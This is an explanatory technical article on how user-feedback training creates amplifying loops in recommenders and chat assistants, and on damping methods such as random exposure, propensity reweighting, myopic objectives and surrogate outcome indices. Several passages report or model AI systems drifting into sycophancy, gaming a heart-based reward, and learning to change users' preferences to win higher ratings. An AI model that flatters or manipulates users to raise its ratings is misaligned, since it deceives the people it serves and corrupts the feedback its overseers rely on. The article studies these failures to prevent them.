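# Techniques for damping amplifying feedback in learning systems

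## How a system's own influence enters its training signal

Many machine-learning systems keep learning from users' reactions after release. A news site's recommender, which picks the articles each reader sees, learns from clicks. A chat assistant can learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on its replies. In both cases the system's own output shapes the data, because readers click only on articles the recommender showed them and users rate only replies the assistant wrote.

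In amplifying feedback, a system's output changes the data it next trains on, so that a deviation grows from round to round. The deviation can start small, such as a lucky run of clicks for one article or a slight tendency to flatter. Engineers usually call this positive feedback, but Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that some fields use "positive" to mean that the results are desirable. Damping the loop means making the deviation grow more slowly or shrink.

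### The loop in a news recommender

Suppose a site publishes 500 articles on Monday and has room for ten on its front page. Its recommender estimates how likely each reader is to click each article, then shows that reader the ten with the highest estimates. The reader opens one or two. The site logs which articles it showed, their positions, and which ones the reader opened. Overnight it retrains the recommender on the log, and the new version chooses the articles for Tuesday's page.

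The log is a poor record of what the reader wanted because it has no data on the 490 articles that never appeared, and clicks on the other ten depend on position as well as interest. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated readers who weigh their preference for an item by its place in the list, using a curve that approximates measured click rates. On that curve, tenth place has about 16% of the weight of first place. An article placed first by mistake gets clicks it would not have had further down, and the retrained recommender treats them as evidence of interest. Chaney and colleagues call this algorithmic confounding, which occurs when a platform models behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations.

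### The loop in a chat assistant

Developers shape chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people or a reward model rate highly. The reward model learns from rated responses to predict how people would rate new ones, so training can score a very large number of responses without further human ratings. In ordinary RLHF, the raters are annotators who follow written guidelines. When the raters are instead the product's own users, the assistant's influence on them can affect the ratings used to train it, which creates a feedback loop.

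In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe such a system at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can press on a reply to leave a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The team assembled a million logged replies, raised the share with hearts to a tenth, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. The chat model then wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one. Training also used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

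Finally, the team ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behavior. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts drew 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone was also bubblier, and when the team pushed the heart reward too hard, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Farewells presumably scored well because users had often left hearts at the end of a conversation. The experiment covers only one pass through the feedback loop, so it doesn't show whether the effect would grow once the next reward model trains on hearts that users gave to the bubblier assistant.

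Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users work in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has the model write responses, rates them using several reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs data as one of those signals. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

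User reactions enter at a second point, when the company decides what to release. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Han and colleagues recommend their reward model as one check on new releases, because across ten model versions its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The score therefore predicts hearts well, but it is a weak safeguard against a fault that users reward with hearts, because the training and the check would both miss it.

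### Loop gain

Loop gain, written g, is the factor by which one round of deployment and retraining multiplies a deviation. If e(t) is the size of the deviation in round t, then

e(t+1) = g·e(t)

Say a recommender gives celebrity news 10 percentage points more of the front page than readers would choose for themselves. The gain decides what becomes of the excess:

| Round | Excess at g = 0.8 | Excess at g = 1.2 |
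|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 61.9 |

Reducing g from 1.2 to 0.8 is enough to make a one-off error fade, so a damping technique does not have to bring g to zero.

A standing bias is harder to deal with. If raters have a fixed taste for flattery, they add a push b in every round, and the equation becomes e(t+1) = g·e(t) + b. With g below 1, the deviation settles at b/(1 − g), so at g = 0.8 a push of 2 points ends up as a deviation of 10. The loop is stable but still multiplies the bias by five. An assistant that grows more flattering over several updates therefore doesn't by itself show that g is above 1, because it may be approaching a level set by a constant push.

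Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, use the same equation for a reader's interest in an item, with 1 + k in place of g. Interest can grow without limit in their model, but a share of a front page cannot, and real loops flatten out. Pagan and colleagues note that saturation can stabilise a self-reinforcing system. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, list several reasons a loop would level off: people have limited time, they hear from friends and family, and many recommenders include a step that forces some variety. The equation best describes the early rounds, while the deviation is small.

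### Two equally good articles

A feedback loop can give two articles very different click counts even when readers like them equally. This can happen when a site shows the articles in proportion to their past clicks, even if each starts with one click and a display of either is equally likely to earn another.

The next click is equally likely to go to either article. If article A gets it, A leads by two to one and has a two-thirds chance of getting the click after that. So the chance that A gets both of the first two new clicks is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gets both is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they get one each. In general, after n new clicks, every possible split between the articles has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). In the long run, A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so half the time one of the two identical articles ends up with more than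 three quarters of the clicks.

This process is called a Pólya urn. Its loop gain is exactly 1 on average, because the expected share after the next click equals the current share. Gaps arise by chance, and the process has no tendency to close them. The share settles down only because each new click is a smaller part of the total.

A site may show the leading article more than in proportion to its clicks, as a front page does when it gives the top spot to whichever article is ahead. Suppose the site shows articles in proportion to the square of their clicks and counts only clicks from the latest round. A lead of 51 to 49 becomes 52 to 48 in the next round. A lead of 60 to 40 becomes 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4.

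Under the general rule, the system shows each article in proportion to its past clicks raised to a power p, counting all past clicks. If p is below 1, the shares even out, and if p = 1, the rule is the Pólya urn. If p is above 1, one article eventually receives every further click. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, worked out when this happens with two competitors. A clear leader can take a long time to emerge, but a lead is very hard to lose once many clicks have accumulated. An article with 52% of a great many clicks will almost certainly never fall back to 51%, so a damping technique has more to undo if it is introduced late.

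People behave somewhat like the urn. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 participants listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of songs and bands. Others also saw download counts, and were randomly split into eight "worlds", each with its own counts. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without counts, and different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity, as a very simple recommender would. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so the loop has the most influence when items are equally good, like the two articles.

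*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a system that displays popular advertisements in larger type. Larger type brings more clicks, which bring still larger type, so a briefly popular advertisement can become permanently dominant. The designers wanted clicks to measure which advertisements were useful, but the effect of the display rule overwhelmed that signal. The example comes from earlier work on ad placement by Léon Bottou and colleagues. The paper also suggests training a reward function in advance and then fixing it so that the system cannot influence it, but notes that a fixed reward function cannot keep learning.

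### Two routes of influence

A system influences its own training data in two ways. It determines which outputs have any data in the log, and it changes the people who give feedback. These effects often occur together, but a remedy for one may not affect the other.

Pagan and colleagues sorted the examples in 24 papers into five types of feedback loop. They call one type an "ML model feedback loop", in which a system's decisions affect which outcomes enter its log. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lent to them, and a hiring program learns only about the skills of people the company hired. Similarly, if a chat assistant has stopped disagreeing with its users, its log contains hardly any ratings of disagreement, so the next reward model has little data on how to score responses that disagree.

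The log also depends on which users stay. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users left a platform when it did not recommend them anything, and newcomers tended to resemble the users already there. One group shrank from about half of the 1,000 users to 89 users after 10,000 steps. Similarly, people who dislike flattery might stop using a chat assistant, and their thumbs-down ratings would then no longer enter the log.

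Pagan and colleagues call the route through people an "individual feedback loop", a form of what other researchers call auto-induced distributional shift. A reader who sees a lot of one topic may come to like it more, and then the clicks reflect real interest. Jiang and colleagues built their model to separate this effect from the recommender's selection. They found that under mild conditions, a reader's response to exposure drives their interest in an endlessly repeated item to an extreme of liking or dislike. The recommender's choices affect how fast that happens.

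Displaying a score can change the judgements it is supposed to report. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, 2013) describes a randomised experiment on a news-aggregation site. According to MIT News, the researchers altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct fake negative ratings, so the same feedback loop can amplify a change in one direction and damp it in the other.

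In 2023, researchers had still not settled how strong the route through people is in real recommenders. Stray and colleagues divided the loop into three links: what people engage with affects what the system shows, which affects what they think, which affects what they engage with. They found some evidence for each link, often with small effects, but no study of a real recommender that had measured all three together. They also pointed out that the algorithm determines only the first link, while psychology and the rest of society determine the other two.

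### Five techniques

Random exposure shows some outputs by chance rather than because the system ranks them highly. A related technique uses a holdout population, a randomly chosen group of users whom the company keeps away from a change, or from the learned system, for a long time. Reweighting adjusts logged data for a change of policy, the rule (usually a trained model) that assigns probabilities to the outputs a system may show. It multiplies each logged reaction by an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of that output divided by the old policy's. Slow outcome measures score an output by what happens well after the interaction, such as whether the person comes back, regrets the time spent or reports better well-being. A short-sighted, or myopic, objective credits an action only with its immediate reward, so influence on later inputs adds no reward. Developers collect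 reference data independently of the system, keep it fixed across training rounds and mix it into each one.

Random exposure and reweighting both address influence that enters through the logged data. Random exposure creates data about outputs the system would otherwise show rarely or never. Reweighting corrects for how often the old policy showed each output, though it cannot supply reactions to outputs nobody saw. Neither helps if readers' tastes have already changed, but a holdout population can at least reveal the change by serving as a comparison group.

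Slow outcome measures and myopic objectives both address the route through people, but they conflict. A slow measure includes the system's later effect on a person in the reward. A myopic objective excludes that effect, so the system has no incentive to change anyone, although it may still do so by accident. Reference data dilutes the system's influence through both routes, provided that the data comes from people the system has not already changed.

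## What theory says about random exposure and reweighted logs

If a recommender always shows the ten highest-ranked of its 500 articles, collecting more data cannot reveal how often readers would have clicked the other 490. Suppose one of those is a report on local schools. The log would be identical whether readers would have clicked it 1% of the time or 30%.

A model can still estimate the response from clicks on similar articles. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call this the direct method in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. Engineers fit a model of how people react to each output, then average its predictions over the outputs that a new policy would show. They typically fit the model without knowing which policy they will later evaluate, so it may be accurate for outputs the new policy rarely shows and poor for those it often shows. The reward model that Han and colleagues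 use to check releases at Meta is a direct method. Their approach also worked for several signals besides hearts, but they warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

Even plentiful data on an output can mislead if the system chose who saw it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure did better overall because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones, which are easier to treat. A recommender creates the same problem when it shows an article mainly to readers who seem likely to click. Assigning treatments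 or articles at random removes the problem, because the choice then doesn't depend on stone size or a reader's interests.

### Exploration rules

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy exploration. On a small share of visits, ε, the system picks an output uniformly at random, and on the rest it picks the one it ranks highest. With 500 articles, a single slot and ε = 10%, the top article has a propensity of 0.9002 and every other article has 0.0002. Over 100,000 visits, each of the other articles gets about 20 displays, whether it is promising or hopeless, and about two clicks if its click rate is 10%.

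Thompson sampling concentrates on outputs that might turn out to be the best. The system keeps a probability distribution for each output's click rate, which narrows as data accumulates. For each visit, it draws one value from every distribution and shows the output with the highest draw. Suppose article A has 90 clicks from 900 displays and article B has 10 from 100. If the system began by treating all click rates as equally likely, B's distribution is about three times as wide as A's, and B has a slightly better than even chance of getting the next display. An article whose distribution lies far below the leader's gets almost no displays. That saves clicks, but the article's tiny propensity makes the log harder to use later.

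Random displays weaken the feedback loop directly, though not by much. Suppose a site shows two equally good articles in proportion to their past clicks, as in the Pólya urn, but decides a share ε of displays by coin toss. If A has a share s of past clicks, its expected share of new clicks is (1 − ε)s + ε/2. This share is 1 − ε times as far from an even split as s is, so the loop gain drops from 1 to 0.9 when ε is 10%.

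A steeper rule needs far more randomness. If the site shows articles in proportion to the square of their clicks in the latest round, the gain near an even split is 2. Mixing in random displays reduces it to 2(1 − ε), so the site would have to choose more than half of its displays at random to bring the gain below 1. Wholly random recommendations would remove the loop, but *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) points out that this would degrade quality unacceptably. The paper's CAFL algorithm adjusts the training weights instead. Modest exploration is therefore useful mainly for the data it produces, provided the next round of training uses that data correctly.

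### Dividing by the propensity

Suppose readers would click either of two articles 10% of the time. Over 1,000 visits, the site shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and gets exactly the results one would expect:

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 90 | 10 |
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clicks divided by propensity | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated click rate over 1,000 visits | 10% | 10% |
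| Standard error (percentage points) | 1.0 | 3.1 |

A looks nine times as popular as B on raw clicks. Dividing each count by the propensity estimates how many clicks the article would have had if the site had shown it on all 1,000 visits, and the two estimates are equal. B's estimate is less precise because it rests on only ten clicks, each counted ten times, so its standard error (last row) is three times as large as A's.

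Here clicks per display would have given the same answer (90/900 = 10/100). Propensities become necessary when the chance of a display differs between visitors. Suppose half of 1,000 visitors are football fans, who click a match report 20% of the time, while the others click it 2% of the time. The site shows the report to fans with probability 0.9 and to the others with probability 0.1. The report gets 90 clicks from fans and one from the others. With 500 displays, that is a click rate of 18.2%. Dividing each group's clicks by its propensity gives 90/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 110 clicks per 1,000 visits, or 11%, which is the true average.

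The general version is the inverse-propensity estimator, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. Write x for the situation, a for the output, r for the reaction, μ(a|x) for the old policy's propensity and π(a|x) for the new policy's probability. The estimated value of the new policy, from n logged events, is

V = (1/n) · Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. To see why the estimate is unbiased, fix a situation x. The old policy shows output a with probability μ(a|x), and people's average reaction to it is some number R(x,a). The output's expected contribution to the sum is then

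μ(a|x) · [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · R(x,a) = π(a|x) · R(x,a)

Summing over all outputs gives the average reaction the new policy would have received. The propensities cancel only if they are above zero, so the old policy must have some chance of showing every output that the new policy might show. A rule that always shows the top ten gives the schools report a propensity of zero, so reweighting the log cannot estimate the reaction to it.

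If the site ranks articles by these estimates, an article's expected score no longer depends on how often the site showed it last time. In the two-article example, the loop gain falls to zero on average, compared with 0.9 under random displays alone. Chance errors can still put an article ahead for a round, but that lead doesn't make it more likely to lead in the next.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply the estimator to film ratings. They distinguish cases where the system alone controls who sees what, so its designers know the propensities, from cases where users choose what to watch and rate. In their example, horror fans rate mostly horror films and romance fans mostly romances. Low ratings are therefore scarce in the data, and averaging errors over only the observed ratings makes a bad predictor look better than a good one.

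When users choose the items, engineers have to estimate propensities. A wrong estimate biases the result. If engineers believe B's propensity is 0.2 when it is really 0.1, they will estimate its click rate at 5%. Schnabel and colleagues argue that the estimates only have to be better than assuming every rating was equally likely to appear, and in their tests even poor estimates did better than no weighting.

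A chat assistant combines the two cases. The developer controls which reply appears, but users decide whether to rate it, and few do. If people who dislike a reply tend to leave without rating it, the chance of a rating depends on what the rating would have been. One of Schnabel and colleagues' methods can correct for this, but it needs a small sample of ratings on randomly chosen items. For an assistant, the developer would have to ask for ratings on a random sample of replies and get most users to answer.

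### Trading bias for variance

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. If B's propensity were 1 in 1,000, the site would show it about once in 1,000 visits. About 90% of the time, those visits would produce no clicks on B, and the estimate would be 0%. In most of the remaining cases there would be one click, which would be weighted by 1,000 and make the estimate 100%. These errors average out over many repetitions, but a recommender that ranks hundreds of rarely shown articles this way will place those that happened to get clicks at the top.

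Weight clipping reduces the noise from large weights but biases the estimate. Suppose the old policy showed article C on one visit in 1,000 and article A on all the others, and the new policy would show C on one visit in 20. Both articles have a true click rate of 10%. Each display of C then has a weight of 50, and with 1,000 logged visits the estimate for the new policy is typically off by 1.8 percentage points. If the engineers discard events with weights above 10, they lose C's contribution and underestimate the click rate by 0.5 points on average, but the typical error falls to 1.0 point. With 100,000 visits, clipping makes the estimate worse, because the typical error without clipping is only about 0.2 points and the clipped estimate is still about 0.5 points too low. A sensible threshold therefore rises with the amount of data.

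Bottou and colleagues show how to bound the bias from clipping. Importance weights average 1 over the old policy's data, so the drop in that average after clipping measures how much of the new policy's behaviour the log barely covers. In the example with C, the remaining weights average 0.95. Since a click rate must lie between 0 and 100%, the clipped estimate can be too low by at most 5 percentage points. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty from a small sample, but the site has to explore more to reduce the uncertainty from clipping. For training, they recommend choosing the policy with the best lower bound, since the policy with the highest estimate may score well only because of a region with hardly any data.

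They tested the approach on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An advertisement needs a minimum score to appear above the search results, and the team multiplied that minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on 22 million result pages. They used the resulting log to estimate how lowering the minimum by 18% would change the number of advertisements, clicks and revenue. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate slice of traffic that ran with the lower minimum.

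They also got more from the same log by weighting by the probability of the page instead of the probability of the score. Users see only the advertisements that result from the scores, and many different scores produce the same page. Weighting by the page left less of the new policy's behaviour unexplored and extended the range of changes they could estimate accurately.

The doubly robust estimator combines weights with the direct method. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied it to choices like these. Let m(x,a) be the model's predicted reaction, and m(x,π) its average prediction for the outputs that the new policy would show in situation x. Then

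V = (1/n) · Σ { m(x,π) + [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · (r − m(x,a)) }

The estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted data to correct the model's errors. If the predictions are right, the errors average zero, so bad weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the correction removes any bias in the predictions. For article B, suppose the model predicts a click rate of 8%, and the log has ten clicks where the model expected eight. The two extra clicks count ten times each, which adds 20 clicks per 1,000 visits, or two percentage points, and brings the estimate to 10%. The estimate can still be wrong if both the predictions and the weights are wrong. Dudík and colleagues regard this as the usual situation in practice, so they analyse how errors in each affect the result.

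How much noise a doubly robust estimate removes depends on the type of feedback. For B's clicks, the standard error falls only from 3.1 to 3.0 points, since no model can predict which individual readers will click if they all have the same 10% chance. If B instead receives star ratings that average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error falls from 0.39 stars with plain inverse-propensity weighting to 0.08 with a doubly robust estimate that uses a prediction of 4. Most of the plain estimator's noise comes from chance variation in how often the site showed B, and the prediction removes that part. Self-normalising, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, gives about the same improvement here but adds a small bias.

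### When the output is text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so a developer who runs the model can log the exact propensity of every reply. Ordinary sampling already provides some random exposure. But if the developer always takes the most likely token, each prompt has only one possible reply, and the log is as uninformative as the top-ten recommender's. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens have a milder form of this effect.

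Free exploration of this kind mostly varies the wording. Suppose an assistant disagrees with its users in one reply out of a thousand, and those replies receive hearts at Meta's average rate of about one in a thousand. A million logged messages would then contain about 1,000 disagreements, of which about one would have received a heart. To learn how users react to disagreement, the developer would have to deliberately make it more common.

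Importance weights can also become very large or very small because they multiply over tokens. If a new model gives each token of a reply 1.05 times the probability the old model gave it, the weight of a 200-token reply is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If the ratio is 0.95, the weight is about 1/28,000.

In a simple model, the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For 200-token replies, the median weight is then 0.018, and a million logged replies are statistically equivalent to about 335 replies from the new model. For 400-token replies, they are equivalent to less than one. Weighting each token separately keeps the weights from becoming extreme, but it ignores how the new model changes the text before each token.

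The doubly robust estimator fails less visibly. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, consider a developer who has human ratings for an old model's replies but only an automated judge's scores for a new model's replies. They prove that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction term is usually close to zero too, so the judge's errors remain in the estimate. Occasionally an enormous weight makes the estimate jump. A developer who calculates the estimate only once will probably get a number that looks stable but barely depends on the human ratings.

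Their alternative compares replies by meaning. A separate model turns each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. OTROPE then chooses weights for the old replies so that, as a group, they resemble the new replies as closely as possible, and uses those weights to correct the judge. It needs no token probabilities. Xiang and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between replies from two models, by estimating how often a target model's replies would win. A group of small language models served as the judge. The average errors, in percentage points of the win rate, were:

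| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Judge corrected by its average error on old replies | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| One large model as judge, uncorrected | 15.3 | 22.8 |

Two limitations weaken the comparison. Xiang and colleagues treated the models as black boxes and used a classifier to approximate the importance weights in the first two rows, so the test doesn't show how those methods would have done with exact token probabilities. On a second benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, OTROPE's error was 10.3 points against 12.5 for the doubly robust estimator, but OTROPE's error varied by nearly 8 points between runs.

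The guarantee behind the method also weakens quickly as embeddings become more complex. If the replies vary along ten independent dimensions of meaning, halving the part of the error bound that depends on human ratings takes about a thousand times as many ratings. The proof assumes that the judge makes similar errors on replies with similar embeddings. That assumption could fail for sycophancy, since a flattering and a frank answer to the same question may share most of their content and so have similar embeddings.

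Developers can also avoid the problem by making fewer choices. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and learns only which of 1,000 prompts to give it for each user. Even 1,000 options make ordinary importance weights noisy, so the paper weights by the probability of producing a sentence similar to the logged one. Users react to the sentence and never see the prompt, so this is the same step Bottou and colleagues took when they moved from scores to pages. A broad definition of "similar" reduces noise but adds bias, much as clipping does.

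In a test with 50,000 logged film descriptions, the learned prompts improved on descriptions written without a prompt about five times as much, on average, as competing methods did. A model trained on film ratings generated the clicks, so the result doesn't establish how real users would respond.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) uses data from real users, though only seven of them, with 280 rated replies. The coach chose only which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. With so few options, the weights stayed manageable, and a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of them. The system hadn't logged its propensities, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.

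The estimated overall reward was highest for using a tool on every turn, at 0.30 against 0.04 for never using one, though the confidence intervals overlapped. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, the same policy did worse on both satisfaction and task outcomes. A sample of seven students is too small to establish whether that pattern is real, but the example shows how a correctly weighted average can favour a policy that harms some users.

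Agents take many steps to complete a task, so the importance weights would multiply over steps as well as tokens. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a simulator on logged runs and letting the new agent act inside it. This extends the direct method to whole tasks without importance weights, but any error in the simulator carries over into the estimate.

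### Changes in the people who rate

All the weighting methods above assume that people's reactions to a given output stay the same. Dudík and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of rewards for an action in a given context does not change over time. Bottou and colleagues call their version the isolation assumption and ask how a system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions".

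Suppose that months of a celebrity-heavy front page raise readers' click rate on celebrity news from 10% to 15%. A randomised log will record the 15% accurately, and reweighting will carry it into the estimate for any new policy. The figure is correct for today's readers, but a third of it comes from the system's own influence, and the next model will train on all of it. Likewise, if users of a chat assistant get used to praise and start to rate frank replies lower, reweighting with perfect propensities will reproduce the lower ratings exactly. It will also reproduce any taste for flattery that users had from the start. Reweighting can bring the loop gain through the log close to zero, but it does not change the gain through people.

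Bottou and colleagues recommend checking the assumption with additional measures, such as human ratings of ad relevance. They also work out how advertisers would adjust their bids after a very small change to the system, but consider it impractical to model several weeks of accumulated effects on users and advertisers. Their Bing experiment could not have detected such effects on users. To match the isolation assumption, the team assigned versions by page view, regardless of who was searching, so the same person could get both. A gradual change in users' habits would have affected both sides of the comparison equally, and detecting it would take a holdout population.

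## What theory says about short-sighted objectives and slow outcome measures

Reweighting cannot undo changes in the people who rate, but developers can also change which consequences of a reply count towards its reward.

A learner that takes the future into account multiplies the next step's reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A myopic objective sets γ to 0. Suppose a chat assistant can send reply A, which earns a rating of 1 now, or reply B, which earns 0.8 now and raises the next rating by 0.5. B is worth 0.8 + 0.5γ, so the learner picks A when γ is below 0.4 and B when it is above.

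Which choice is better depends on where the extra 0.5 comes from. B may have explained something that makes the next conversation go better, in which case a myopic learner gives up a real benefit. Or B may have made the user easier to please, for example by encouraging them to rely on the assistant's opinion. If the assistant then sends B every time, the ratings rise to 1.3, although each reply is still worth 0.8 by the user's original standards. The ratings are the same in both cases, so no value of γ can distinguish them.

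Another possible reply, C, is flattery that earns 1.2 but lowers the next rating by 0.5 because the user finds out the advice was poor.

| Reply | Rating now | Change in next rating | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 0.4 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| C | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The learner picks C, the flattering reply, when γ is below 0.4 and B when it is above. Reply A is never the single best choice. A slow outcome measure works like a high γ. It penalises C for the later disappointment, but it also rewards B for making the user easier to please.

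### How the horizon affects influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a system rewarded by a user's ratings. These depend on the user's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if its horizon is longer than two steps.

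A more general result holds for a user with two possible states and an irreversible change between them. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, making the change is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the initial loss happens once while the gain recurs. For example, a change that loses 50 points and then adds one point per step makes up the loss after 50 steps. The reward after the change is based on the changed user's own ratings, so the condition can hold even if the original user would have been appalled by the change.

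A short horizon prevents a system from learning to influence people in ways that take many steps to carry out or to make up for an initial loss of reward. It doesn't prevent clickbait, which works in a single step. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a myopic recommender always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it because disillusioned readers give lower rewards later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward, which won't happen if people keep giving high ratings to something that is bad for them.

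### Objections to myopia

Even if every training run is strictly myopic, the company's choice between models may not be. Suppose a company trains several assistants on immediate ratings alone, then releases the one with the highest total rating over ten test conversations per user. An assistant that always sends A scores 10. One that happens to favour B scores 0.8 in the first conversation and 1.3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12.5. The company releases the second assistant and builds the next version from it, although no training run rewarded influence on later ratings.

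Model selection is then an outer loop with a longer horizon than the training inside it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that an automated outer loop of this kind can produce far-sighted behaviour in learners trained myopically. A company that compares a handful of versions a year selects much less strongly, but its choices add up over many releases. The company could make its release test as short-sighted as the training, but the test would then miss the disappointment that follows reply C.

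*Open Problems with Myopia* raises a different objection, arguing that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. In its example, a button gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But if every agent presses it, each one after the first ends up with −9, when each could have had 0 if none had pressed. An agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned in the same way might therefore not press it.

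Uncertainty about time could have a similar effect. If the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that assigns more than a 10% chance to already being past that step scores higher on average by not pressing it.

Both arguments apply only to a system that reasons about its own situation and about other versions of itself. Ordinary training also discourages the behaviour, because pressing the button always scores higher within the current episode. Selection between models is the more practical concern for today's feedback loops, because it does not require such reasoning.

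### Predicting slow outcomes from early measures

A slow outcome measure has a practical drawback too: waiting six months to score a reply would hold up training. Companies can instead predict the outcome from early signals. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method for doing this. Analysts start with older data that includes people's background characteristics X, several early measures S and the eventual outcome Y. They use it to estimate the average outcome for people with given early measures and characteristics:

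index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then run a short experiment, calculate the index for each participant, and compare the two groups' averages. Suppose that in the older data, each extra day of use in the first week goes with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of still using an assistant after six months, and each thumbs-up with a 1-point higher chance. If a new version adds half a day and 0.2 thumbs-up per user, the predicted effect on six-month use is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 percentage points.

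Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which had randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients to take part or not. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records, and fitted to data from three other places, predicted 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, but it later faded, so assuming it would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points, so the early measures need to cover enough time.

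The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing that affects the outcome also determines who gets the treatment, once the analysts adjust for background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Comparability:** the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the older data and in the new experiment.
- **Surrogacy:** once the analysts know someone's early measures and characteristics, knowing which group that person was in tells them nothing more about the outcome.

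Surrogacy requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the early measures. Even then, it fails if something unmeasured drives both. People with more free time, for example, may use an assistant more in the first week and also stay longer. The index would then overstate how much retention a company gains by increasing early use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

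Another problem is that a permanent change to a product keeps affecting people after the early measurements end, as Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. For example, an assistant's flattering tone in month three can drive users away or make them dependent, and no measurement from week one fully captures that effect.

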